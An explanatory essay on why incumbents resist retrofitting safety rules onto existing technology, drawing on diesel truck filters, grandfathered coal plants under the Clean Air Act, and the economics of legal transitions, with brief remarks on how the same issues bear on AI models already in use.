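# Resistance to Retrofitting Safety Requirements onto Technologies Already in Use, and What It Implies for AI

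## What is a retrofit requirement, and how does it differ from a rule for new products?

A diesel particulate filter is a porous ceramic honeycomb that traps the soot in an engine's exhaust. Every diesel truck built in the United States since 2007 has one, according to *Evaluation of Particulate Matter Filters in On-Road Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicle Applications* (2015), from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator. In a new truck, the filter is installed on the assembly line, in an exhaust system designed with room for it. *Costs of Emission Reduction Technologies for Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (Posada, Chambliss and Blumberg, 2016) estimates that a filter for a 12-litre engine costs about $1,400 to make. To fit the same kind of filter to a ten-year-old truck, a mechanic installs it in a workshop, in place of the original muffler (CARB, *Heavy-Duty DECS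 Installation and Maintenance*), and the owner loses income from the truck during the work. *Diesel Retrofit Technologies and Experience for On-road and Off-road Vehicles* (Kubsh, 2017) gives a retrofit price of $8,000 to $20,000, depending on engine size.

The $1,400 figure is a manufacturing cost, while Kubsh's range is what a buyer pays, so the two are not directly comparable. For some other parts, Posada and colleagues assume that the retail price is 2.5 times the manufacturing cost. If the same ratio applied to the factory filter, it would sell for about $3,500, and the retrofit would still cost two to six times as much.

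A retrofit requirement obliges owners or makers to change products or systems already in use, while a rule for new products applies only to those made after it takes effect. California, for example, required truck owners to add filters to trucks they had bought years before. Governments have imposed retrofit requirements on boilers, buildings, railways and telephone networks, often against strong opposition. Lawmakers now have to decide whether rules for artificial intelligence should also cover existing systems, because many were in wide use before the first AI laws took effect.

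The opposition comes mostly from incumbents, meaning anyone with an established stake in a technology as it stands, whether they make, own, operate or use it. A haulage firm with forty paid-off trucks is an incumbent, and so is a farmer who drives a single old truck to market.

### What a lawmaker can do about existing units

The usual alternative to a retrofit requirement is grandfathering, which exempts what already exists from a new rule, either temporarily or permanently. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, exempted existing power plants from the standards it set for new ones. Grandfathering is one form of what *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) calls vintage-differentiated regulation, in which a rule's strictness depends on when a product or plant entered service. Such a rule can also set looser limits for older equipment instead of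 exempting it. Kubsh reports a CARB proposal for roadside smoke tests that would allow exhaust opacity of 30% for trucks of model years 1991 to 1996 without filters, 20% for those of 1997 to 2006 without filters, and 5% for any truck with a filter.

For a unit already in service, a lawmaker has four choices:

- exempt it for good;
- exempt it for a time;
- require changes to it by a certain date;
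- withdraw it from use.

Actual rules mix these, and California's 2008 truck rule used the last three. Heavy Duty Trucking's *CARB Adopts Retrofit Regulations* (2008) reported that owners had to start installing filters in January 2011 and that nearly all vehicles would have them by 2014. This is a phase-in, a schedule of dates by which successive groups of existing units must comply. Fleets of three or fewer trucks got an extra year, and some farm vehicles got longer, according to Transport Topics' *CARB Adopts Emission Rules; Truckers Decry Added Costs*. For each truck a fleet retired between July 2008 and January 2010, it could also delay compliance for another truck by one year. By 2023, trucks in most of the state needed an engine of model year 2010 or newer, so owners had to retire older engines even if they had paid for filters.

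Permanent exemptions usually come with a modification trigger, a clause that ends the exemption when the exempt system changes substantially. An old American power plant loses its exemption if its owner makes a major modification that significantly raises its emissions. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, offers a rationale for such clauses. A regulator cannot easily see what new equipment would cost each owner, but it can see how much an owner is spending on renovation, and installing new equipment is cheaper when a factory is already half dismantled. However, Shavell also shows formally that some owners will keep their renovations just under the threshold to preserve the exemption.

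Shavell's paper also contains a test for when an exemption makes sense in the first place. Write h for the harm an accident would do, p(old) and p(new) for its probability with the old and the new safety device, c for the price of the new device and T for the cost of switching. Leaving the old device in place is better for society when

p(old) × h < c + p(new) × h + T

A safety device can be worth requiring in a new factory but not in one that already has an older device. Suppose an accident would do $500,000 of harm, and its probability over the factory's remaining life is 10% with no device, 8% with an old one and 7% with a new one costing $9,000. In a new factory, the new device reduces the expected harm from $50,000 to $35,000, so the company spends $9,000 to prevent $15,000 of harm. In a factory that already has the old device, the expected harm falls only from $40,000 to $35,000, so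 the company spends $9,000, plus the cost of removing the old equipment, to prevent $5,000 of harm.

Much of this argument depends on the old unit already having some protection. A truck with no filter gains nearly the full benefit from getting one, so the case for exempting it has to rest on cost alone. Shavell also limits the argument to durable precautions, meaning those that keep reducing risk after someone has paid for them. This limit matters for software. Inspecting tanks for leaks, for example, takes new effort each week, and past inspections don't make future ones easier. Shavell argues that rules for this kind of precaution should change for everybody, and knows of no law that lets some drivers keep following an old speed limit.

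### How long an exemption lasts in practice

An exemption covers only the units that are still running, so its importance depends on how fast they disappear. If a share r of the old units retires each year, the fraction remaining after t years is

(1 − r)^t

If 5% of the old units are retired each year (r = 5%), about 60% are still in use after ten years (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If r is 50%, only 25% are left after two years (0.5^2 = 0.25). An exempt unit stays in service for another 1/r years on average, which is 20 years in the slow case and 2 years in the fast one. The same exemption therefore allows ten times as much use of the old technology in the slow industry as in the fast one. A lawmaker can write a rule for new products and wait if turnover is fast, but if it is slow, that rule leaves most of the risk in place for a decade or more. Stavins identifies power plants and buildings as cases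 where this "short term" is very long.

Trucks are nearer the slow end. Kubsh gives 15 to 20 years as a common life for a diesel engine, and an r of 5% corresponds to an average life of 20 years. California aimed to cut diesel soot by 85% by 2020. At 5% a year, about half of the trucks on the road when factory filters arrived in 2007 would still have been running in 2020, far too many for an 85% cut unless those trucks were driven very little. CARB gives this slow turnover as its reason for regulating trucks already in use.

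The formula is a simplification. Real machines retire slowly at first and then quickly, and old ones tend to work fewer hours. The value of r also depends on the standard itself, because a strict standard for new units makes them more expensive and gives owners a reason to keep exempt ones running, an effect known as new source bias.

### Why changing an old unit usually costs more

Retrofits are expensive partly because the equipment is hard to fit into an existing plant. The US Environmental Protection Agency's manual for estimating the cost of pollution controls (EPA, 2017) describes having to "shoe-horn" equipment into plants whose designers left no room for it. A reactor that removes nitrogen oxides from a power plant's exhaust can take up thousands of square feet and works best directly behind the boiler. Many of the boilers were over thirty years old and had been built before such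 reactors were a proven technology. Owners may need extra ducts, fans and heaters to connect the reactor, and at awkward sites a helicopter to lift parts onto the roof. If the work does not fit into a scheduled shutdown, they also lose production.

Cost analysts account for the extra cost of installing a system at an existing site with a retrofit factor, which they multiply by the cost of the system. If the old site adds 50% to the cost, the factor is 1.5. For a simple device at the end of a smokestack, the addition may be only 1% or 2%. EPA gives no general figure because each installation is unique, and it calls choosing the factor as much an art as a science.

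That uniqueness makes retrofits more expensive. A truck maker designs one exhaust system and builds it many thousands of times, whereas old trucks come in many designs and have been maintained well or badly. CARB's *How to Find and Install DPFs* starts by telling owners to look up their engine's model year and "family", because CARB approves each retrofit filter only for specific engines. According to Kubsh, the testing for an approval costs the filter's manufacturer between $250,000 and $1 million, sometimes more, and that cost is spread over few sales. Americans had bought a little over 100,000 retrofit filters since 2001, divided among dozens of approved devices, while more than 4 million newer highway engines had factory filters.

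A retrofitted filter also depends on the truck's engine, its fuel and how it is driven. The simpler type of filter cleans itself by burning off trapped soot, but the exhaust must reach roughly 220 to 250°C for much of the working day. The exhaust of a truck that drives slowly around a city with light loads may not get that hot, and a filter with its own means of heating costs about 50% more. The fuel must be low in sulphur. A worn engine that burns oil will clog the filter, and the filter hides the black smoke that used to alert mechanics to engine problems. When California truckers complained that their filters were failing, CARB investigated and traced most of the trouble to engine faults and poor maintenance. CARB was defending its own rule, but the finding fits what Kubsh reports about filters on construction machines in Europe.

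A retrofit can be better value than a new-product standard even when it costs more per unit. EPA's *Diesel Retrofit Technology* (2006) put the cost of truck retrofits at $11,100 to $69,900 per ton of particulates removed, compared with $14,200 for the 2007 standard for new engines. At the low end of that range, retrofits cost less per ton, presumably because a dirty truck that covers many miles has a lot of soot to remove.

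### Software and AI models

Software makers can avoid most of these costs. A company can write a correction once and send it over the internet to every copy, at almost no expense per copy and without a workshop visit. Shavell's T, the cost of switching, is then close to zero, and the argument for exempting old units is much weaker. But this holds only while the maker can still reach the copies and the machines running them can take the new version. Software also has interdependent parts, because customers write other programs that rely on how the old one behaved. Shavell counts staff training and reporting procedures among durable investments, and a firm that has built both around a program may have to spend a lot to adapt to a change that cost the program's maker very little.

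An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a file containing billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train it by having computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model predicts text well, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Other companies build products on the finished model, such as a customer-service assistant or a tool for programmers, by sending it text and using its output, usually with their own instructions and filters added. The EU's AI Act calls a model that can do many different tasks and serve in many products a general-purpose AI model. Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and customers reach it over the internet, so the provider can change or withdraw it. Any change also affects every product built on the model, including those whose makers were content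 with the old behaviour. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The developer can publish a safer version later, but copies already downloaded stay as they were until the people who hold them replace them.

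## Why do makers, owners and users of existing technology resist?

A retrofit requirement can do far more good than harm and still fail, because the people who would pay for it are often easier to organise than the people it would protect. Suppose a rule would cost ten firms $100 million each and give 50 million people a benefit worth $40 each. The firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $2 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion.

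Suppose also that a $20 million campaign by either side would shift the chance of the rule passing by 50 percentage points. Any one of the ten firms would gain by funding the whole campaign against the rule, since it would spend $20 million to cut its expected loss by $50 million. The public could fund the campaign in favour for 40 cents a head, for an expected gain of $20 each. But a $10 donation would pay for only one two-millionth of the campaign. If the campaign's effect is proportional to its budget, that donation would raise the donor's own expected benefit by a thousandth of a cent.

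Olson (1965) argues in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a self-interested member of a large group will leave the cost of a campaign to others, because success benefits everyone in the group, including those who gave nothing. He calls a group latent when it is so large that nobody would notice whether one member had contributed. He calls it privileged when at least one member would gain even after paying the entire cost, as each of the ten firms would. Groups of intermediate size may or may not act. Most industries have few enough firms to be privileged or intermediate. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, for example, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The developers of the most capable AI models are also few enough, and they lobby actively.

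Olson argues that an individual industry has outsized influence on questions that matter mainly to itself, but that the business community as a whole is a latent group. It failed to stop the growth of progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. A retrofit requirement usually applies to a single industry, the case in which his theory predicts the strongest opposition.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, extends the explanation to voters and legislators. A voter with $40 at stake has little reason to spend time learning what a rule would do. A legislator who denies an industry what it wants may face a better-funded opponent at the next election, and gets little credit from voters who never heard of the decision. Stigler used this to explain how industries obtain favours such as import quotas, and he thought that industries had sought most of the regulation they were under.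 That last claim has held up less well, because industries have opposed new regulations too often to ignore, as ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, points out. In later versions of the theory, an industry can count on being heard but has to compete with any other group that organises.

Large groups sometimes defeat retrofit requirements. Californian car owners did so in the 1960s, according to a 1986 study that Stavins quotes, while the future buyers of new cars, who would pay for stricter factory standards, did not form a comparable interest group. Olson's theory does not easily explain this, since car owners number in the millions. This may be partly because owners get a separate bill for retrofitting a car they already have, whereas the cost of a factory-fitted device is included in the price of a new car. Angry owners can also vote against a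 politician without joining an organization.

### Strict rules for newcomers

Incumbents sometimes welcome regulation. In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that a limit on pollution can raise the profits of the firms it restricts, and Stavins sets out the steps. In a hypothetical industry, identical firms each sell 1,000 units at $10, which just covers their average cost, including a normal return on capital. A regulator then limits each firm's pollution, and the only way to comply is to produce 10% less. With fewer goods on the market, the price rises to $12. Even if average cost rises to $11, each firm earns $1 per unit above a normal return, or $900 in total. A much tighter limit could raise average cost more than it raises the price, which would eliminate the gain.

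A tax on pollution would take money from the same firms. According to the economist Gary Yohe, Buchanan and Tullock argued that this difference leads regulated firms to prefer direct limits, and that governments so often choose limits over taxes because these firms have the means to press politicians for them.

But the extra profit attracts new firms, whose output pushes the price back down. Incumbents can keep the gain only if something limits entry, and a stricter standard for new plants does so by raising newcomers' costs. Grandfathering can therefore be worth more to an incumbent than the cost of the retrofit it avoids. In practice, firms can also cut pollution by installing equipment instead of producing less, and then the effect on profits depends on how strict the standard is.

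In one of Stigler's examples, the newcomer was a technology, the truck. By the early 1930s, trucks had begun to take freight from the railways, and every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer and trucks therefore competed less, and where the roads were better. The finding about roads could also be explained without railway influence, because heavy trucks damage poor roads. His other statistical test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering, gave weaker results, which he acknowledged were not robust.

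The same economics explains when incumbents switch sides. If a rule raises the market price by Δp per unit and costs a particular firm k per unit to meet, the firm gains, at unchanged sales, when

Δp > k

Compliance costs vary, so a firm whose costs are well below the industry average may support a rule that its competitors oppose. A firm that has already installed the equipment has little left to pay, and it loses its advantage if the regulator excuses the others. For this reason, some California truckers sued to keep a rule strict after complying with it.

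Exempting existing owners can help a new law pass, but it can also create a lobby against later reform. *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016) discussed the American power plants that Congress had exempted. Revesz, a law professor, argued that lawmakers grant exemptions partly to win the support of existing owners, who then have a huge incentive to spend money on keeping and widening the exemption.

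### Investments made under the old rules

Owners also object that it is unfair to change the rules after they have invested. Lawyers call this a reliance argument. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, replies that the risk of a new law is much like other business risks, which governments normally leave to investors and the market. Owners who expect compensation or an exemption have less reason to prepare for change. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares them to people who build too much on flood plains because they expect the government to cover their losses.

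A company designing a factory might see a 30% chance that a later rule will require a $50 million retrofit. Spending $5 million now to leave space for the equipment would cut the cost of the retrofit to $20 million, an expected saving of $9 million (0.3 × $30 million). The company will leave the space if it expects to pay for the retrofit, but not if it expects an exemption.

Kaplow also considers the reliance argument circular. Owners can reasonably expect an exemption only where exemptions are customary, so their expectations cannot settle whether exemptions should be customary. As for hardship, much regulation falls on large companies with many shareholders, each of whom bears a small part of the loss. This point applies better to an electricity company than to a farmer with one truck. Kaplow accepts that individuals are averse to risk and may misjudge it, but he generally expects private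 insurance to protect them more efficiently than government relief.

Shavell gives the strongest answer to Kaplow's argument. He accepts it under strict liability, where a firm pays for whatever harm it causes and chooses its own precautions. Under a regulatory standard, however, the firm had to install the device the regulator prescribed, so expecting a later exemption could not have led it to choose a worse one. In Shavell's view, exempting the firm is therefore good policy whenever a new device would fail his cost-benefit test.

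Shavell concedes in a footnote that regulators do not control every decision that affects risk, and leaving space in a factory is one they do not control. His answer also assumes that regulators grant exemptions only where they are worthwhile, but Olson and Stigler give reasons to expect that well-organised groups will get them regardless. He does not defend the usual argument for protecting reliance, which is that unstable rules discourage investment. Fewer firms will enter a hazardous business if standards may rise, but Shavell argues that too many enter anyway, because a firm that meets the standard does not pay for the harm it still causes.

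Another possible reason for resistance is distrust of governments. Kaplow's main argument assumes that the new rule is good, but legislatures can also single out unpopular groups or seize assets, and investors who fear this will stay away. Kaplow takes this danger seriously and accepts that society suffers when investors anticipate the seizure of assets in general, but he argues that it benefits when they anticipate a rule against dangerous assets. Exemptions may also reduce opposition to a good rule, though he warns that politicians may compensate only the influential losers, and that firms will lobby harder for special privileges if they expect compensation for losing them.

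Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018), in *Prospective Grandfathering*, note that even unsuccessful claims for compensation can put political pressure on lawmakers, because the owners' grievances seem legitimate. They propose sunrise rules to protect investors without discouraging them from planning ahead. A government adopts such a rule now, but it takes effect at a stated later date. Similarly, an American city that bans adult bookshops from a district may let an existing one stay long enough for its owner to recover the investment, and in many states it can then close the shop without compensation. Serkin and Vandenbergh would start that period before the ban. Under their proposal for gas-fired power plants, anyone building one would know from the outset that it might be allowed to run for only about thirty years.

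### Customers as a lobby

Users are normally a latent group, but a company that serves them can pay to organise them. In 2017 the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry used the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for building a business when changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Such a company tries to grow quickly while the rules are unsettled, so that by the time a regulator acts, a ban or an expensive requirement would take something away from many voters.

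Olson's theory helps to explain why this can work. The company has enough at stake to fund a campaign alone. It also has its customers' contact details and can make it easy for them to complain. A ride-hailing firm, for instance, can add a button to its app that lets customers send a complaint to the mayor in a few seconds. Olson observes that a group organised for another purpose has already spent the money and effort needed to organise.

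He describes an earlier case in American farming. From 1914 the federal government shared the cost of advisers who taught farmers better methods, and many states would fund an adviser only in counties where farmers had formed an association. Advisers helped members first, which gave each farmer a personal reason to join. The associations combined into the American Farm Bureau Federation in 1919. It had 466,000 members by 1921 and helped win a good deal of farm legislation.

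Customers have a reason to help a company resist a safety requirement only when they would lose something they'd notice, such as a low price or a familiar feature. The company would probably find it harder to rally them against a change that leaves the product working as before. Customers' support shows that they value the product, but people who never use it may bear much of the risk.

### Sound objections

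Incumbents who oppose a retrofit out of self-interest can still be right. The retrofit may not work on old equipment, may create a new hazard, as diesel filters do by hiding a failing engine's smoke, or may cost more than replacing the unit early. William Bumpers, a lawyer who represented about eight ageing coal-fired plants, objected to the cost in the discussion with Revesz and colleagues. He said scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust, would cost about $500 million for a 600-megawatt plant, and that small old plants could not justify spending on that scale while competing with new gas plants. Ignoring interest, $500 million comes to $20 million a year for a plant with 25 years left, and $100 million a year for one with five.

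Bumpers had an obvious interest in the outcome, but other people can check the price of a scrubber, the plant's remaining life and the price of gas. One test of an objection is whether it contains a claim that someone without a stake can check. A warning that a rule will destroy an industry fails this test unless the objector says which plants would close and when.

Anyone with the figures can compare a retrofit's cost with the protection it adds, as Shavell does for two rules on existing houses. Moving a house that stands 30 feet from the road to meet a new 50-foot minimum would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and the benefit would be mostly aesthetic. Connecting a house with a septic tank to the sewer is relatively cheap and may bring large long-term benefits. American law commonly exempts existing houses from new setback rules, but courts have upheld orders to connect existing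 houses to the sewer.

Another way to judge an objection is to ask whether the objector would accept an equally protective alternative. The owner of an old power plant who thinks scrubbers are a waste of money could agree to close the plant by a fixed date, or pay for an equal reduction in pollution elsewhere. An owner who rejects every such alternative is probably objecting to the cost of any protection. The test is unfair where no equivalent exists, as security specialists said of proposals to give the police access to encrypted messages.

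The case for an exemption also depends on how long it lasts. Shavell argues that the case for exempting a power plant weakens with time, because old plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve. Today's retrofit costs are therefore an argument for delay, but a permanent exemption needs further justification. A firm also invites suspicion if it demands strict standards for new plants but calls any standard for its own plants unworkable. Some difference is reasonable because retrofits usually cost more, so Revesz asks how large the difference is and whether it has an end date.

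Bumpers said that forcing every major polluter to install controls in 1970 would have been wasteful, and pointed out that many plants without controls still do not contribute to violations of federal air-quality standards. Jack Lienke, who wrote a book on the subject with Revesz, replied that in 2010 about 40% of Americans lived in areas that failed at least one of those standards. Both can be right, and together their points support requiring retrofits at plants whose pollution reaches those areas, including upwind plants in other states, and exempting the rest.

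## What happened when old power plants were exempted from the Clean Air Act?

In 1970 the US Congress provided for national emission limits on new coal-fired power plants but not on existing ones. Coal contains sulphur, which leaves the chimney as sulphur dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs and causes acid rain. Large boilers begun after 1971 could emit at most 1.2 pounds of it per million British thermal units of heat, and owners could often meet that limit by buying low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress added a stricter programme, New Source Review, which again exempted existing boilers. Owners of large new boilers now needed a permit before construction, and they had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise have produced. In practice this meant installing a scrubber (Bialek, Gregory et al., *Still your grandfather's boiler*, 2022).

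Lawmakers expected the old plants to close on their own, because power plants were then thought to last about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants more than twenty years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues. On average, about 2.2% of the remaining boilers retired each year (0.978^41 ≈ 0.40).

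Congress meant the states to control pollution from old plants. Oren (2016) explains in *Struggling for Context* that the 1970 law relied on federal air quality standards. Each state had to draw up a plan to meet the standards that protected health within three years, and it could make old plants clean up or close. The national limits on new plants were meant to stop regions with clean air from attracting industry with lax rules.

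The state plans worked badly. In the discussion with Revesz and colleagues, Jack Lienke said that many states did not enforce their limits, and that when they did sue, the courts gave the plants later deadlines. Some owners built taller chimneys, which cleaned the air near the plant by sending the pollution to other states. Congress restricted that practice in 1977 but let owners keep the tall chimneys they had already built.

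Revesz and Lienke call the exemption the Clean Air Act's tragic flaw. Lienke suggested that Congress could have started old plants on a lenient standard and tightened it over time, as it did for water pollution in 1972. Oren replies that a federal permit system already covered existing water polluters, and that in 1970 coal seemed to be losing the electricity market to oil and nuclear power. The 1973 oil embargo and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident then kept coal plants in business. Oren's reply defends the 1970 law better than the 1977 one, because by 1977 Congress had seen seven years of disappointing progress and widened the gap between old and new plants anyway. Oren traces the scrubber requirement to an alliance of environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal, who feared that new plants would buy low-sulphur coal instead.

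### How the exemption kept old plants running

An owner replaces an old plant when keeping it costs more than building and running a new one. Suppose an old plant costs $50 million a year to run and maintain, and this cost rises by $1 million a year as the plant ages. A new plant would cost $60 million a year, including repayment of its construction cost, so the owner replaces the old one after ten years. If the new plant must have a scrubber that adds $8 million a year, the owner waits eighteen years.

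The exemption also affects how much an old plant runs in the meantime. Electricity companies generally use the plants with the lowest running costs first. A new plant's scrubber uses chemicals and electricity and raises the fuel needed per unit of electricity by around 2%. The added cost can put the new plant behind an old one in that order, so the old plant runs for more hours.

Together these effects make up new source bias, which also leads drivers to keep old cars longer. Stavins shows that, because of this bias, a stricter standard for new plants can raise total pollution until the old plants close, since it delays the construction of plants that would have been cleaner than the old ones anyway.

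Small differences in the retirement rate add up over a plant's life. Suppose owners would retire 3% of the remaining old boilers each year without an exemption and 1.5% with one. After 30 years, 40% of the boilers would remain without the exemption (0.97^30) and 64% with it (0.985^30).

Documents from a lawsuit against Duke Energy, an electricity company, show that by the late 1980s some of its exempt plants had deteriorated so much that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of their boilers to keep the plants running instead of scrapping them. The work cost several times as much as the whole generating unit originally had, though inflation may account for some of the difference.

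### How large was the effect?

The best estimate comes from *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2022 working paper. It found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. Those figures imply a 4% annual chance of retirement without the exemption and 1.6% with it, a wider gap than in the illustration above.

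In their working paper, Bialek and colleagues assembled records on 1,238 boilers at 429 power plants between 1985 and 2017. Owners retired 542 of the boilers in that period. In the raw data, the exempt boilers ran less and were more likely to have closed, but they were also older and smaller. The researchers used regressions to adjust for age, size, the sulphur in the coal, the local electricity market and other pollution rules. They compiled a new dataset of state sulphur limits for these regressions, because a strict state can force an exempt boiler to clean up. The exemption had less effect where state limits were strict, as one would expect if it works by saving owners money.

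The result depends on those adjustments. Nearly all exempt boilers are older than regulated ones, so a regression cannot completely separate the effect of the exemption from that of age. Comparing boilers that entered service shortly before and after the rules changed reduces this problem. In the working paper, this comparison gave smaller effects in the same direction, but too few boilers of that age had retired to test survival reliably. Bialek and colleagues argue that the remaining error probably makes their estimates too low, since newer boilers were more efficient and should have had an advantage. They also had to work out from incomplete records which boilers were exempt, and they left out four states, including the major coal users Ohio and Pennsylvania.

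The estimates of harm are much less certain than the estimates of behaviour. The working paper put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at $65 billion in 1998, the worst year. That figure came from about 1.5 million extra tons, which works out at roughly $43,000 a ton. The journal version gives up to $2.5 billion a year and calls the calculation conservative. The damage estimate thus fell by a factor of 26, although the estimated effects on behaviour grew. (The working paper had found 787 extra hours a year and a 1.5-point lower chance of retirement.)

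Other researchers have found weaker or more limited effects. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, report that plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to retire than plants elsewhere, the opposite of what new source bias alone would predict. But those plants were much less likely to retire if the surrounding areas were also strict, which would have made a nearby replacement expensive too. Bushnell and Wolfram call this suggestive evidence that the exemption prolonged plants' lives. A 1999 study of printing and paint factories, which Bialek and colleagues cite, found no significant effect on the age of the facilities. The bias may be strongest where required equipment is very expensive and old units can last for decades.

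### The fight over "routine maintenance"

Under the Clean Air Act, an old plant loses its exemption if a physical change raises its emissions, but not if the work is routine maintenance. The line between the two was never clear. The EU's AI Act has a similar modification trigger.

The first major power plant case concerned the Wisconsin Electric Power Company, which wanted to overhaul several old coal units. In 1988 EPA decided that the work would extend the units' lives and was not routine. A federal court agreed in 1990, although it rejected EPA's method of predicting the increase in emissions. EPA brought few other cases until November 1999, when the Justice Department sued seven electricity companies and acted against the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over projects going back 15 to 20 years. The government wanted the owners to install modern controls or shut the plants. It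 also sought penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation, or about $10 million a year.

The companies said they were stunned. They argued that EPA had redefined ordinary repairs, such as replacing steam tubes and turbine blades, as major modifications. EPA replied that the rule had not changed and that these projects had increased the plants' capacity and extended their lives.

Much of the legal argument was about how to measure an increase in emissions. Suppose a plant emits 2 tons of sulphur dioxide an hour and breaks down so often that it runs for only 5,000 hours a year. After its owner replaces some worn tubes, it runs for 6,000 hours. Its hourly emissions are unchanged, but its annual emissions rise from 10,000 tons to 12,000. The industry wanted an hourly test, under which the plant would keep its exemption. EPA's lawsuits relied on annual emissions, so the plant could lose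 its exemption because of the repair.

Each test has a drawback. Under the hourly test, an owner can keep an old plant going indefinitely as long as it never pollutes faster than before. The annual test can penalize an owner for making a plant more reliable or efficient. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed to replace failing turbine blades with a better design that would save fuel. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output to its earlier level.

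The National Coal Council, an industry body, called New Source Review the greatest barrier to improving the efficiency of existing units. Bushnell and Wolfram tested whether the threat of enforcement had discouraged owners from investing. They compared exempt plants without scrubbers to plants that already had them and so had much less to lose. When enforcement became more likely in the late 1990s, the plants without scrubbers cut their capital spending by more than the others did. The rule apparently did discourage investment, as the industry had said, but Bushnell and Wolfram found no discernible effect on operating costs or fuel efficiency. Their draft dates from 2006, so it covers only the first few years after the lawsuits, and worn equipment may take longer than that to affect fuel use.

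In 2003 EPA tried to settle what counted as routine work by defining it generously. Under the rule, an owner could replace parts with equivalent ones without losing the exemption if the project cost no more than 20% of the price of replacing the whole unit. In principle, an owner could have rebuilt a unit in five such projects. A federal appeals court struck the rule down. In the 2007 Duke Energy case, the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that EPA had to use the hourly test. Between 1999 and 2015, investigations of modifications led to settlements in which 275 boilers lost their exemption, according to research that Bialek and colleagues cite. The trigger eventually applied to many old plants, but only after decades of weak enforcement and years of litigation.

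### The industry's reading of the law

*EPA's NSR Enforcement Policy* (Rivkin, Casey and DeLaquil, 2006), written for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, argues that Congress never intended to make old plants install modern controls after a grace period. It points out that Congress set a deadline when it wanted one. Existing plants had three years to comply with the rules on toxic air pollutants, but New Source Review has no such deadline. At least three later Congresses also considered requiring scrubbers or similar equipment at old coal plants and decided against it. On this view, some members of Congress predicted that the old plants would soon retire, but their prediction had no legal force.

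The point about deadlines is a strong argument about what the statute requires, but it does not show that leaving out a deadline was good policy. Rivkin and colleagues agree with Revesz on much of the economics, since they acknowledge that the high cost of new plants led owners to do more to maintain their old ones.

Rivkin and colleagues also argue that other programmes were cleaning up the old plants more cheaply. Over about twenty years, sulphur dioxide emissions from electricity companies fell by 32% while demand for electricity rose by more than 56%. William Rosenberg, who ran EPA's air office under President George H. W. Bush, told Revesz and colleagues that, apart from carbon dioxide, the Clean Air Act had worked very well with the exemption in place, but that this depended on making new rules from time to time. One of the most important rules, the Acid Rain Program, applied to old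 plants. The fall in pollution is therefore evidence against requiring a scrubber at every plant, but not against regulating plants already in use.

### How the Acid Rain Program reached the old plants

In 1990, Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which capped national sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and divided the cap into one-ton allowances. Owners had to hold enough allowances to cover their emissions, and they could buy and sell them. The programme covered mainly large coal plants in the late 1990s and all major generating plants from 2000. An owner could install a scrubber, switch to low-sulphur coal, run dirty units less or buy more allowances. One company, Illinois Power, mostly carried on as before and bought allowances.

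The government gave existing plants many of their allowances for free. It based each plant's share on the fuel the plant had burned between 1985 and 1987, multiplied by a standard emission rate and adjusted to fit the cap. This was also a form of grandfathering, but it gave owners very different incentives than New Source Review did.

Suppose an allowance to emit one ton sells for $200, and an old plant emits 10,000 tons a year, all covered by free allowances. If low-sulphur coal would cut emissions in half at a cost of $150 per ton avoided, the owner can spend $750,000 on the coal and sell the 5,000 spare allowances for $1 million. Each ton emitted uses up an allowance the owner could have sold for $200, whether or not it was free, so an old plant has the same reason to cut pollution as a new one.

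The owner also kept receiving allowances after closing the plant, whereas an exemption from New Source Review has value only while the old plant stays open. Bialek and colleagues therefore think the free allowances probably did not affect when owners retired boilers.

The free allowances compensated incumbents for some of the cost, and coal interests also won a concession. Rosenberg recalled that Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia offered to let them support the bill if the government funded research into cleaner ways of using coal. The president agreed to a $5 billion programme. As Kaplow warned, politicians compensated influential losers, but these losers accepted a rule that covered their existing plants.

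Oren notes that the programme caused some owners to install scrubbers and others to change their coal. Its share of the 32% fall in emissions is harder to determine, because the fall was measured over a period that began before the programme did, and other rules were also in force. The programme did not remove new source bias. Old plants now had to pay for each ton they emitted, but new plants had to pay and also install scrubbers. The price of an allowance ranged from one cent to $860 in the years Bialek and colleagues studied, and when it was low, an old plant kept most of its advantage. According to the working paper, the exemption still accounted for about 0.5 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 2017, down from 1.5 million in 1998.

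The advantage shrank as natural gas became cheaper and EPA issued more rules that applied to existing plants, including limits on mercury. The working paper finds no statistically significant effect on operating hours after 2010. In 2016 William Bumpers, the lawyer for ageing coal plants, predicted that owners would retire about 100 of the country's 330 gigawatts of coal capacity by 2025. He attributed this to the plants' age, existing regulations and the low price of gas.

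### The rules in 2026

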